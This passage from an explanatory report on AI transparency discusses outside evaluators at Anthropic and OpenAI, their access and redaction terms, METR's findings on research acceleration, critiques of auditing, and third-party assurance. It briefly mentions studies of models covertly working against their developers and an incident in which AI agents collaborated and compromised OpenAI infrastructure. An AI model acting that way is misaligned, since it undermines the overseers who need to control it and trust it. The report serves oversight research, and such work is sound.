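Providers collect some of this information but generally publish neither the details nor the totals. Most let users send feedback, for example, but few published summaries of it or explained what happened afterward. Anthropic's reports on how people use its models were an early exception. Much of the research on labor and the environment came from academics and civil society groups.

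Pratt and Tanjaya attribute the silence partly to missing standards, which let each organization argue that documentation is somebody else's job. Privacy rules and contracts can also stop deployers from passing data to providers, and a company that documents harm may attract lawsuits and bad publicity. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that deployers may be best placed to collect usage information and providers to combine and publish it. They also want policymakers to consider mandatory documentation where commercial incentives conflict with the public interest. Mandatory documentation seems right for incidents, because companies have an incentive not to disclose them.

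The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by academic researchers, scores major developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies. Use and impact after deployment were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

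Readers of even a good company report have to trust the people who wrote it, though an outsider who has seen the evidence can reduce that problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has therefore begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which will publish its own assessments. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

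In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

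| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
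| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto; METR may say whether a redaction was justified | Two reports; statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

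The terms for METR come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic's announcement. The terms for Apollo Research come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

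The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most because an unreleased model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident. Under Transluce's terms, the public would not see findings about such a model. However, OpenAI must let Transluce give its full, unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also state publicly what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused.

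According to Anthropic, which signed it, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also commits signatories to working with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible. As the table shows, arrangements that would all count as partnerships with outside evaluators can differ considerably.

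### What METR found in Anthropic's August report

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider with access can add. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible.

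According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two", which was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two. The insurer would leave out the same kind of information if it reported a 3.4 percent claim cancellation rate only as "below the threshold".

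METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low. They disagreed mainly about speed, and METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models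 were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

Formal rights to veto or redact a review are a poor guide to how much the public will learn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing. That review used only the company's internal report, so it contained far less that Anthropic would want to keep secret. The November assessment went deeper, and readers saw less of the evidence behind it.

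### Criticism of the limits on outside checks

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face incident had a narrow scope. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they studied the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, using about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from July 7 to 13. They therefore did not cover the agents' earlier message boards or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs, so the public account of why OpenAI did not act on the earlier warnings relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

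METR had itself called for much broader investigations, in which outsiders could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The July investigation fits that description. Its investigators thanked OpenAI for providing data and arranging conversations with staff, and called this an excellent precedent.

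Critics make a similar complaint about the November agreements. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and approves of the assessors, but argues that the terms fall short of the September 12 pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

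More access would not satisfy every critic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses those ties, and also that it shares a research center with some AI lab staff. Its November review, published after this criticism, weakens the charge that it cannot contradict Anthropic. But METR still has no authority to make the company act on the judgments it publishes.

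Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether "auditing" is the right word. Financial auditors compare accounts with settled standards, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also do not usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. If this is right, evaluators mostly offer expert judgment. Hiding the evidence then does more harm than in an ordinary audit, because other experts cannot test that judgment.

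### An outside check for an ordinary deployer

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which examines a system's results, from assurance, which also examines how the organization produced them. Their method starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. The assessor interviews those people, rates the work against a table of good practices, and writes a report with recommendations.

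The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that it is usable and can find problems specific to one system. They do not claim to have shown that better processes cause better results, because showing that would take long studies across many organizations.

The insurer could hire an assessor for a week each year and should include the better terms from the table above in the contract. The assessor would choose which records to examine and would report directly to the board. The insurer could remove customers' personal data from any published version of the report but could not change the conclusions. The assessor would state how many passages the insurer had removed and why.

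One check would be to pick 20 closed findings at random and repeat their retests. If five still failed, the true share of closed findings that the insurer had not fixed could be from about 10 to 50 percent. Even 10 percent would justify reopening the register and testing the rest.
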